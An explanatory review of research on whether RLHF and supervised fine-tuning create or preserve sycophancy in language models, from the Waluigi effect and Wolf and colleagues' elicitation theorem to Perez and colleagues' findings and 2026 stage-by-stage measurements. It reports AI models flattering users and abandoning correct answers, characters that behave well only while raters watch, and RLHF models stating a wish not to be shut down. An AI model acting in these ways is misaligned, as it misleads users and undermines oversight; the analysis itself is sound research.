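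Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy on a given prompt is β · log(M_B / M_rest), or zero if that quantity is negative. In the worked example it is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which just cancels the raters' bias. They prove that the model this penalty produces is the closest to ordinary RLHF's optimum among all models no more sycophantic than the reference. They also describe a single penalty for all prompts, since calculating one for each would be impractical.

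The correction proposed by Shapira and colleagues is difficult to apply because it requires detecting when a model agrees with a falsehood during training, and users often only imply their views. A model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. Even a perfect version would keep sycophancy at the reference model's level, including whatever supervised fine-tuning had added.

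They tested the condition for amplification. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements had a higher average reward. Best-of-N selection then made an SFT model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

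This supports the theory less than it might seem to, because a reward that favours agreement would be expected to select for agreement. The answers were also written on instruction, whereas the theorem concerns answers that the reference model gives without such instructions. The 30–40% figure is more informative. On most of these prompts the average reward favoured correction, so the same preference stage can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, and the overall result depends on the mix of questions. Over the full set of prompts, a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor, though that comparison does not include a base model.

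### The Waluigi effect

A model can be expected to drift towards what its raters like. A more surprising claim, called the Waluigi effect, is that training towards a trait makes its opposite easier to elicit. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Proponents think of a language model as a weighted mixture of characters who might be speaking. A courteous reply fits a sincerely courteous character (a "luigi"), but it also fits a hostile one who is pretending (a "waluigi").

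Part of the case is that text containing a rule often also shows someone breaking it. A forum that bans a topic probably has members who keep raising it, and a fictional citizen who praises a tyrant early in a story often joins the rebellion later. A model that has learned this pattern may continue a list of prohibitions with someone breaking them. This is plausible for rules written into a prompt, as Sydney's were. It applies poorly to preference training, where the reward is a number used to adjust the model's weights, and the model does not have to interpret that number as part of a story.

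Another argument is that describing an assistant who is honest, polite and averse to violence takes a lot of information, but turning each trait into its opposite takes only one more bit per trait. Once training has found the good character, specifying its inverse should therefore take little extra information. Critics answered that pretraining has already supplied concepts like "kind" and "unkind", so training a model to be kind doesn't reduce the information needed to describe unkindness. They also questioned whether most traits have a single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and it is hard to name any opposite of "speaks English".

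The argument might still hold for an elaborate persona that pretraining did not supply, but even then it leaves out the evidence needed to overcome the training. When RLHF divides the odds of B by 148, as in the example, a prompt has to supply about 7.2 bits of evidence just to restore them. Training makes B easier to elicit only if it shortens the description of B by more than that, and the argument includes no estimate of how much shorter the description becomes.

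The theory's boldest claim is that waluigis are attractor states, which a conversation enters and does not leave. A sincerely polite character is always polite, while a waluigi only pretending to be polite is sometimes rude. One rude reply therefore rules out the polite character, but polite replies never fully rule out the waluigi. Given enough turns, the model should end up playing the waluigi. Proponents cited Sydney, which people had seen turn hostile but not friendly again.

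Commenters refuted this with a toy example in which the luigi always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. An A is twice as likely from the luigi, so each A halves the odds that the character is the waluigi. After ten As in a row, the waluigi's probability is about 0.1%. The chance of ever seeing a B rises towards 50% but no higher, because half the time the character is the luigi, which never outputs B. The original argument had treated the risk of a switch as constant at every turn, but each good reply reduces it. The theory's originator accepted the correction.

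Others replied that a language model can use only a limited stretch of recent text. Old evidence drops out, so the waluigi's probability stops falling at some small value, and a small constant risk eventually makes a switch certain. This is right, but the size of the risk depends on how much text the model can use. If the toy model can use only its last ten outputs, a long run of As still leaves a 1 in 2,050 chance of B at each turn. With thirty, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion.

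Limited memory also undermines the idea that the switch is permanent. After a B, ten As in a row push the B out of memory, and the waluigi produces such a run by chance after about 2,046 turns on average. The toy model then goes back to behaving like a luigi. Over a very long conversation it spends about half its time in each state, the same split it started with.

None of this concerns what RLHF does, since the attractor argument applies equally to a model that has only had pretraining. A more modest and sounder part of the theory does apply to RLHF. A pretender who always behaves well in front of raters gets the same reward as a sincere character, so training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If a model starts as a mixture of 90% sincere characters, 9% openly hostile ones and 1% perfect pretenders, training that removes the openly hostile ones leaves 98.9% sincere characters and 1.1%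 pretenders. As in the suppressed form of the pre-existing account, bad characters become much rarer, but all that remain are ones the raters could not detect.

### Why a suppressed behaviour stays within reach

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem based on the idea that a model is a mixture of characters. The paper expresses the model's distribution over text as α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊, where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

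The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The ill-behaved component must stay bad after every prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. And the components must remain distinguishable: each further sentence of text typical of P₋ must supply, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence that the text comes from P₋ and not from P₊. Call this amount d, in natural-log units (Wolf and colleagues call it β, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Under these assumptions some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

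( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by roughly exp(d), so the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds about 6.9/d sentences.

At the exact optimum, preference training with finite rewards can shrink α but cannot make it zero, so if the other assumptions hold, some prompt will always bring the behaviour back. This result concerns incomplete suppression and also applies to base models. It does not support the claim that training increased anything, because for a fixed d a smaller α always means a longer prompt.

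Wolf and colleagues' analysis of conversations also counts against the attractor argument. A well-behaved reply becomes part of the text that the model conditions on, which strengthens the well-behaved component. Misaligning the model over several turns therefore takes more text than doing it in a single prompt.

Any distribution can be split mathematically into two components, but the theorem also requires that they stay distinguishable however long the prompt grows, and nothing guarantees this for a real model. Researchers also have no way to extract P₋ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it with a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, Meta's RLHF-trained assistant, which they had fine-tuned to display the bad behaviour. From this they estimated that a prompt of about three sentences should be enough to misalign the original assistant, close to the length that worked in practice. The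 theorem applies only to the next sentence, so it doesn't establish whether the model would continue the behaviour through a long answer.

One of their measurements does support the increase account. Their estimate of d for a pretrained model was about a fifth of that for the RLHF model, for both behaviours they tried (disagreeableness and anti-immigration views). RLHF may therefore make a bad behaviour less likely while separating it more sharply from good behaviour, so that each sentence of a prompt has a larger effect.

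For example, suppose B has a probability of 5% in the base model and 0.04% after RLHF, and d is 1 in the base model. Raising B to 50% would take about 3 sentences in the base model. After RLHF, it would take about 8 if d were still 1, but only 1.6 if d had risen to 5. In the latter case, RLHF would have made B rarer but easier to elicit, which the Waluigi effect also predicts, though for a different reason.

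Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only two behaviours in one family of models. It also uses a fine-tuned model to approximate P₋ and fits a line to a relationship that the theory gives only as an upper bound. They also remark that pretrained models are easy to provoke into bad behaviour. If that is generally true, the fall in α has outweighed any rise in d, and the base model is still easier to provoke than the preference-trained one.

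## The first comparisons with base models, 2022 to 2023

The most direct way to test whether RLHF increases a behaviour or the behaviour was already there is to measure it in a base model, train the model, and measure again. Researchers at Anthropic did this for many behaviours in a paper first released in December 2022. Their results favoured different explanations for different behaviours. Their best-known finding was that base models are already highly sycophantic, but someone outside Anthropic who ran the same questions on OpenAI's models did not find this.

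### Anthropic's model-written tests

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write 154 test sets on personality, politics, ethics, social bias and risks from advanced AI. For 133, an RLHF-trained model wrote statements that a person or AI system with a given trait would agree or disagree with. A reward model then judged which statements fitted the trait, and the researchers kept the statements it was most confident about, up to 1,000 per trait. In a check by crowdworkers, the majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels.

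The researchers tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared checkpoints after 0, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. By their description, RLHF directly followed pretraining, so no SFT stage confounds the comparison. They had trained the models to be helpful but not to be harmless, which limits how far the results apply to commercial assistants, whose developers usually want both.

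A typical question quotes a statement, asks whether it is something the model would say, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The score for a behaviour is

score = (1/N) · Σ 1[ the likeliest answer to question n is the one that shows the behaviour ]

where N is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Yes" shows the behaviour in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so a model that says "Yes" to everything scores 50%.

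This score depends only on which answer is more likely, not on how much more likely, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in the prevalence of the behaviour. A model that gives the telltale answer a probability of 51% on every question scores 100%, and so does a model that gives it 99%. People who sample answers, as chatbot users do, would see the behaviour about half the time with the first model and nearly always with the second.

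### Sycophancy at zero steps

To test for sycophancy, Perez and colleagues used survey questions on which people disagree: 17 about politics, 109 about philosophy and 32 about research in natural language processing (NLP). Before each question, the user gives a short biography written by an RLHF-trained model. In the philosophy and NLP examples, the user states an opinion on the question that follows. The political biographies only hint at the user's opinion. In one, the user is a 65-year-old Texan who watches Fox News and belongs to the National Rifle Association.

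The 52-billion-parameter models agreed with the user on more than 90% of the philosophy and NLP questions. Sycophancy rose with model size but was similar at every number of RLHF steps, including zero. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models had learned it from internet discussions between people who share views. The reward models gave higher scores to sycophantic answers, so the researchers concluded that RLHF does not remove sycophancy and may encourage models to keep it.

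A related test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that less informed people often get wrong. Larger models were about five percentage points less accurate when the user's biography described someone very uneducated than when it described someone very educated. The gap again held across the numbers of RLHF steps, including zero.

These results appear to support the unnoticed form of the pre-existing account, in which a behaviour is as common before post-training as after it. But the score could have hidden an increase in sycophancy, because it depends only on which answer is most probable. If RLHF raised the probability of the agreeing answer from 60% to 95% on every question, the score would be 100% both times, although people sampling answers would see far more agreement after the training. The flat result shows only that RLHF seldom changed which answer was most probable.

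### Stated wishes and political views

Other behaviours did change with RLHF. Perez and colleagues reported that models with more RLHF training were "much more likely" to express a desire not to be shut down. These models were also more likely to claim conscious experience, to say that they deserve moral consideration, and to favour gun rights, immigration and Buddhism. The researchers suspected that the political views came from the crowdworkers who had supplied the preference data. They presented the findings as some of the first cases in which more RLHF makes a model worse. Proponents of the Waluigi effect later cited the paper in support of their theory.

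In a separate group of tests, which used longer questions with two written-out answers, RLHF increased the models' stated desire for survival and for power. It also made the largest model less willing to accept a proposed new objective the further that objective was from being helpful, harmless and honest.

The same training improved other answers. The models became less inclined to agree with Machiavellian, psychopathic and narcissistic statements, and with the view that the ends justify the means. When they filled in a missing pronoun for a worker, their choices followed the real gender balance of occupations less closely. On some tests the base model and the RLHF model gave much the same answers. The researchers considered a few of these worrying, and inferred from them that pretraining on human text is partly responsible for undesirable behaviour. So although people cite the paper as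 evidence that RLHF makes behaviour worse, it also contains evidence that bad behaviour was there before RLHF.

Perez and colleagues also checked whether the reward models could have caused the changes. For each of the 133 traits, they compared whether the reward model and the RLHF model of the same size leaned towards the trait or away from it. At the two largest sizes, the models agreed on at least 95.5% of traits. This fits the idea that RLHF moved the models towards what the reward models favoured. But the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because each reward model also began as a pretrained language model and might have shared many of these leanings with the language model before any reinforcement learning.

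The questions were worded the same before and after training, so the change in the answers is real, but a model that picks the answer saying it would rather not be shut down does not necessarily have that wish. Perez and colleagues warn that a model may write "I desire wealth" merely because that sentence is a likely continuation of its training text. A base model also has little information about who "Assistant" is supposed to be, so its probabilities may average over many possible speakers with opposite opinions. RLHF replaces that mixture with a more definite character, so some movement away from 50% would be unsurprising on almost any topic, including gun rights and shutdown.

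Another reason to distrust the largest model's reports about its desires is that, after RLHF, it gave wrong answers to questions about its abilities, which the researchers could check. It confidently claimed that it could use the internet and process images and audio, none of which it could do.

Perez and colleagues argued that stating such goals is not dangerous in itself but suggests that a model may act on them. They did not test whether models do. A test would give a model a task and some tools, let it learn that someone is about to shut it down, and record whether it interferes. The base model would need the same test, and if it did not interfere, the reason might be only that it could not carry out the task. Without such an experiment, the shutdown result is good evidence only that RLHF changed what these models tend to say when asked directly. That still has some importance, since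 a chatbot that tells people it is afraid of being switched off may affect them whatever it would do.

### The rerun on OpenAI's models

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found the sycophancy result hard to believe. The prompt gives a base model no evidence that "Assistant" shares the opinions of "Human", so a well-calibrated predictor should not be confident that it does. After the paper appeared, nostalgebraist ran Anthropic's NLP questions on a range of OpenAI models and measured the average probability they assigned to the answer that agreed with the user.

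| Model | Training | Average probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| curie (small) | Base model | 48% |
| davinci | Base model | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 93% |

(FeedME is OpenAI's fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs.)

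That first attempt was quick and hard for others to reproduce. People kept citing the Anthropic result, so nostalgebraist repeated the analysis in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), using code that anyone could run, and found the same pattern. davinci scored 53.7% for sycophancy, and davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI had released days earlier, scored 53.5%. Sycophancy did not increase with size in the base models, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were again highly sycophantic. In the comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI reported a score of 56.7% on 1,000 questions for the GPT-4 base model, which was not public.

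The most useful comparison in these numbers is between code-davinci-002 and two models descended from it, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Agreement rose from 57% in the base model to 95% in text-davinci-002 and 93% in text-davinci-003, so OpenAI's post-training greatly increased sycophancy on this test. RLHF was not necessary for the increase, because text-davinci-002 was post-trained only with FeedME, although some of the outputs it learned from may have come from models trained with RLHF.

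FeedME did not guarantee it either, since text-davinci-001, a FeedME model, scored 60%. nostalgebraist guessed that OpenAI had used different feedback data for the later models. A different base model could also have contributed.

The 93% is less exact than the other figures. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely next tokens, and for text-davinci-003 the disagreeing answer was often not among them, so in those cases nostalgebraist treated the top answer as certain. One commenter asked how the RLHF-trained GPT-4 would score, but nobody in the discussion reported a figure. That score would have given a second before-and-after comparison.

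### Why Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed

People discussing the rerun suggested several possible explanations. One of the Anthropic paper's authors thought the statistic might be responsible, because nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities while the paper had counted questions. On questions with two options, an average probability of 53.7% is compatible with any score from about 7% to 100% on the paper's measure, depending on how the probabilities vary between questions. The author reasoned that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to spread its probability over all plausible continuations. A base model might therefore lean only slightly towards the user, but do so on nearly every question.

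nostalgebraist had chosen the average because it is closer to how often a model would show the behaviour in use. Recalculating with the paper's statistic gave very similar results, so the choice of statistic does not explain the conflict. Nobody in the discussion reported the reverse calculation, the average probability in Anthropic's models. We therefore don't know whether Anthropic's base models strongly expected the assistant to agree or only leaned that way on most questions. In the latter case they would have been much less sycophantic in use than "more than 90%" suggests, and not obviously miscalibrated.

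Another commenter noticed that Anthropic's prompts began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", whereas nostalgebraist's went straight to the opening bracket of the answer. Adding the missing words raised davinci's agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%. nostalgebraist reran only some of the models, but changes this small, in opposite directions, cannot account for the gap. Anthropic's prompts also started with an end-of-text marker, and nobody in the discussion reported testing its effect separately.

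A more serious possibility was that the models with "zero steps of RLHF" were not base models. Anthropic's earlier recipe for RLHF began with context distillation. Researchers wrote a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then fine-tuned the model to behave as if it had always just read them. A model trained this way would already be partly an assistant, so its sycophancy would be much less surprising. Ethan Perez, the paper's lead author, had said elsewhere that the study used no context distillation at any point. This agrees with the paper, which calls the zero-step models pretrained language models, but outsiders could not test his claim because they did not have the models.

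The remaining possible explanation was the pretraining text. One commenter expected a base model's sycophancy to depend heavily on both the text and the prompt, because people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others, and a model may continue whichever pattern the prompt resembles. Perez and colleagues' explanation, that the models had learned from forums full of like-minded users, also implies that different text could give a different result. Nobody tested this by training otherwise identical models on different text, which outsiders could not do with either company's models. Later measurements, taken at each stage of training, explain part of the conflict, but in 2023 it was unresolved.

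Size alone cannot be the reason, because davinci hardly favoured the user despite having 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model in the study.

### PaLM and instruction tuning

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a third set of results, from Google's models, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They gave Anthropic's three sets of sycophancy questions to PaLM, a family of base models, and to Flan-PaLM, the versions Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This fine-tuning is a form of SFT and uses no human comparisons between answers.

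Larger PaLM base models were more sycophantic, which matched the results for Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0% (the paper appears to mean percentage points). Instruction tuning increased sycophancy at every size. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement by 26.0%, more than scaling the base model to 62 billion parameters did.

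The trend with size may partly reflect ability. To side with the user, a model must work out which lettered option matches the user's opinion, and Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at this. If so, a near-chance score doesn't show that a small model is less inclined to side with the user than a large one. The same explanation may apply to the trend in Anthropic's models. It fits OpenAI's less well, because the largest base models there stayed close to 50%. It also doesn't explain the effect of instruction tuning at a fixed size, unless the tuning also made the models better at reading the options.

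Wei and colleagues suggest that effect occurs because models don't learn from instruction-tuning data to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. A model that has learned to do what the prompt asks may treat "I agree with this claim" as a hint about the answer it should give. Sycophancy would then be a side effect of learning to be helpful, without any rater having rewarded flattery.

Wei and colleagues also tested agreement with plain falsehoods, using 2,500 incorrect sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to agree with the sums, all the models tended to agree too. Wei and colleagues concluded that the models follow users even against their own knowledge. The evidence for that knowledge is a little weaker than the rejection rates suggest. In preliminary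 tests the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise correct sums, so some of the rejection may have reflected a general tendency to disagree. The researchers reported this test only for Flan-PaLM, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning created the behaviour.

Fine-tuning could also reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues built examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true, and left out claims the model could not already judge correctly. A thousand further training steps on a mixture made up mostly of these examples cut agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The larger models then rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user said, but the smallest model got worse and agreed with all the false sums. This result and the gap between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 suggest that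 the content of the fine-tuning data matters more than whether a developer fine-tunes at all.

ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments by Wei and colleagues, who thought this might be due to extra fine-tuning data or hidden instructions. ChatGPT had been through RLHF, so the result counts against any simple rule that RLHF makes models sycophantic. The test may also miss some sycophancy, since a model can avoid copying a user's opinion on a multiple-choice philosophy question and still flatter the user in ordinary conversation, as many people later found ChatGPT did.

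Wei and colleagues introduced their own measurements by writing that Perez and colleagues had shown that RLHF increases sycophancy. Perez and colleagues had actually reported similar levels of sycophancy at every number of RLHF steps they tested. Later in their paper, Wei and colleagues came closer to that finding, writing that RLHF does not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increases it. Anyone who relied on the earlier sentence would have blamed RLHF on the basis of a study in which it made little difference. The increase that Wei and colleagues measured themselves came from supervised fine-tuning.

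## Sycophancy measured at every training stage

Outsiders could not settle the disagreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results because neither company had released its intermediate checkpoints. By 2026 other developers had published whole lineages, and two groups used them to measure sycophancy at each training stage. Yang and colleagues followed three lineages from base model to release, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Both groups found sycophancy well established by the end of SFT, before any preference training in the same lineage. Their results for base models seem to conflict. Base models gave up correct answers most of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests, but seldom did so when Yao and colleagues merely told them they were wrong.

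### Three lineages on three tests

Yang and colleagues chose SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had released a checkpoint for each training stage. The training data is also public, except for the pretraining text of Llama 3.1, Tülu 3's base model. In the preference stage, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO, and SmolLM3 with a related method called APO. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through RLVR.

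Each checkpoint took three tests:

- SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer. The model answers 500 maths word problems and 500 medical questions. Whenever it is right, another model writes rebuttals in favour of a wrong answer. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, according to a judge model.
- The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' questions about politics, philosophy and NLP research. The models reply in free text, and a judge decides whether each reply sides with the user. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%.
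- ELEPHANT measures what its creators call social sycophancy, mostly in replies to people asking for advice. A judge checks whether a reply reassures the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a premise that it should have questioned.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
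| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the model's score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score by an average of 4.2 percentage points in four comparisons, three of them in OLMo 3. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the preference stage was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

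The 92% figure overstates the role of SFT, however, because it includes sycophancy the base model already had. On the opinion test, Llama 3.1's base model scored 78% of what Tülu 3 scored after DPO. SFT contributed 12.7 of the 19.9 points gained after the base model, and DPO contributed the other 7.2, more than a third. On the philosophy questions alone, SFT added 1.3 points and DPO added 13.2, so the usual view that preference training causes sycophancy is right for that model on those questions.

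OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came during RLVR, a stage that normally involves neither human raters nor example answers.

The table leaves out a stage between pretraining and SFT in which SmolLM3 was trained on reasoning text. That stage cut its SycEval score from 65.9% to 24.5%, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. The drop between the base and SFT columns therefore comes from the reasoning stage, not SFT. On the opinion test, the reasoning stage raised the score to 96.1%, and SFT then lowered it slightly.

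Whether post-training increased sycophancy depends on the kind measured, even within one lineage. From base model to final model, agreement with opinions rose by 20 to 22 points in every lineage and social sycophancy rose by 27 to 34, while SycEval scores fell by 11 to 23.

The opinion scores also bear on the 2023 disagreement about sycophancy in base models. The three base models agreed with the user about 72% of the time, between the nearly even split nostalgebraist found in OpenAI's base models and the much stronger agreement Perez and colleagues reported. The scoring methods differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but the results suggest that nostalgebraist's finding does not hold for base models in general. Post-training then raised agreement well above the base model's level, as with OpenAI's later models.

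### What the averages hide

SycEval's maths and medical questions gave very different results:

| Model | Questions | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 65.6% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 25.2% |
| | Medicine | 66.1% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 | Maths | 76.8% | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| | Medicine | 84.1% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Maths | 54.6% | 27.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
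| | Medicine | 61.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |

The fall in the overall score comes mostly from maths. On medical questions, two of the three final models gave in more often than their base models. In all three lineages, the medical score was higher after SFT than in the base model and then fell in the preference stage, although OLMo 3's rise is within the margin of error. People who blame RLHF would expect the reverse. A likely but untested explanation for the contrast between maths and medicine is that a model that has got better at maths can rework the problem and see that the rebuttal is wrong, which it can't do for a medical fact.

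Pooling the two sets also exaggerates the fall. SycEval counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and post-training made Tülu 3 much better at maths. Judging by the published rates, maths grew from about a third of the questions counted for Tülu 3 to more than half, which lowers the pooled score even if the model gives in as often as before on each kind of question. With both sets weighted equally, Tülu 3's score falls by 10 points instead of 13, and SmolLM3's by 13 instead of 23.

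ELEPHANT's average combines behaviours that increased by very different amounts during post-training. When people asked for advice, the base models reassured them emotionally in 22% to 30% of replies, close to the 19% for human volunteers. The final models did so in 61% to 89%, and most of the increase came with SFT. Avoiding direct guidance increased even more. But the habit of accepting doubtful premises was mostly there before post-training. In a set of statements written to contain such premises, the base models accepted 71% to 81% of them, and the final models accepted 84% to 89%.

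Only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent and relevant, so the size of the jump at SFT depends partly on whether the other replies are counted. Without them, the OLMo 3 base model reassured people 47% of the time instead of 26%, which is still far below the 84% it reached after SFT.

In another part of ELEPHANT, the model is given a writer's account of a personal conflict and must say in one word whether the writer was at fault. The accounts come from a forum whose members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. SmolLM3's base model answered that the writer was not at fault in 0.2% of cases, and OLMo 3's did so in 99.7%. Each model gave almost the same answer whatever the post said, so the scores don't reflect a judgement of the conflict. Yang and colleagues left this measure out of their average, but it shows how easily a base model's score can reflect the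 format of a question.

### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the data used at each stage. Using 450 opinion questions, they compared a model's activations when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a direction in activation space. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and measured how far each example's activations pointed in that direction.

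On average, SFT examples scored higher for sycophancy than preference examples in Tülu 3, lower in OLMo 3 and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models had seen far more SFT examples, about 43 times as many in SmolLM3, 17 times in OLMo 3 and 7 times in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all from SFT. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models' exposure to sycophancy may have been greatest during SFT.

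This evidence is weaker than the test scores, because it is unclear what the direction measures. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths problems that involve no flattery, only invented people, such as a farmer named Mr Johnson who weighs his cattle to check a news report. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track those. When they added the direction to the models' activations, sycophancy rose by 27 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20 in Tülu 3, but by less than one point in OLMo 3.

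Comparing average scores also ignores the gap between preferred and rejected answers. DPO learns from that gap, so preference data can teach sycophancy even if its average score is low. By Yang and colleagues' own measure, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data did favour the sycophantic direction. The number of examples at each stage doesn't show which stage moved the model further.

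The study's most important limitation, already mentioned for Tülu 3, is that preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data in all three lineages and may have passed on habits that their own raters had rewarded. Yang and colleagues found that a separate collection of human preferences from Stanford scored below their SFT and preference data, but this reveals little about how the frontier models acquired their habits. The results show that sycophancy mostly appeared before the preference stage in these lineages, without ruling out a role for human preferences.

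### Firmness and push

SycEval counts how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how strongly the user's claim affects the model and how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and reading the probability the model gave each option.

A model's lead is how far its own answer is ahead of the option that the user names:

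lead = log p(own answer) − log p(named option)

Firmness is the lead before the user says anything. Push is how much of the lead the claim removes:

push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

The model can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as its firmness.

For example, suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the user says it is Sydney. Before the user's claim, a base model gave Canberra 60% and Sydney 20%, so the odds were 3 to 1 and its firmness is log 3, or 1.1. A post-trained model gave them 95% and 1%, so its firmness is log 95, or 4.6. In either model, a push of 2 divides the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4.

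| Model | Odds of Canberra over Sydney, before | Push | Odds after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 to 1 | 2 | 0.4 to 1 | Sydney |
| Post-trained | 95 to 1 | 2 | 13 to 1 | Canberra |
| Post-trained, pushed harder | 95 to 1 | 4 | 1.7 to 1 | Canberra |

The same claim moves the post-trained model as far as it moved the base model, but the post-trained model keeps its answer. In the last row, the claim moves it twice as far as it moved the base model, and it still doesn't switch. Counting only changed answers would make the post-trained model look less sycophantic.

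That count is still the right measure of how often answers mislead, because a user who gets "Canberra" has not been misled. Push is more useful for predicting what happens when circumstances change. A model protected only by its firmness will give way on questions where it is less sure, and it will also stick to its wrong answers when users correct them.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the lineage and the dataset. Accuracy improved by only a few points on three of the four datasets, so most of the increase in the lead did not come from added knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, post-trained models changed their answers on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise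 have got right when the user said "I think the answer is X" before the question. Their base models changed answers more often, even though the claim did not push them further toward that answer.

Yao and colleagues cite a similar result from *Decomposing factual sycophancy in language models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), which found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer, not harder to move.

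### Deference in the prompt

Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim and how strongly. The speaker might be the user, a professor, a stranger or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They ranked these claims by how much each influenced a model, then made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim had more effect than the unreliable stranger's. The direction of the difference was the same for the base model and the released model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. Some sources therefore already influenced the base models more than others, and post-training mostly kept the order.

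This is strong evidence that the order comes from pretraining, but the effects in base models were small. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Much of the apparent deference is therefore a tendency to pick a letter that has just appeared in the text. In base models, claims by the professor and the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

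Post-training raised this extra effect to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in Llama 3.1 and its descendant Tülu 3. In the first three, post-training therefore increased the model's deference while making its answers firm enough to hide the increase. It also led every lineage to give the unreliable stranger's claim slightly less weight than a bare mention, whereas the base models had given the two about as much weight as each other.

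### Giving way in conversation

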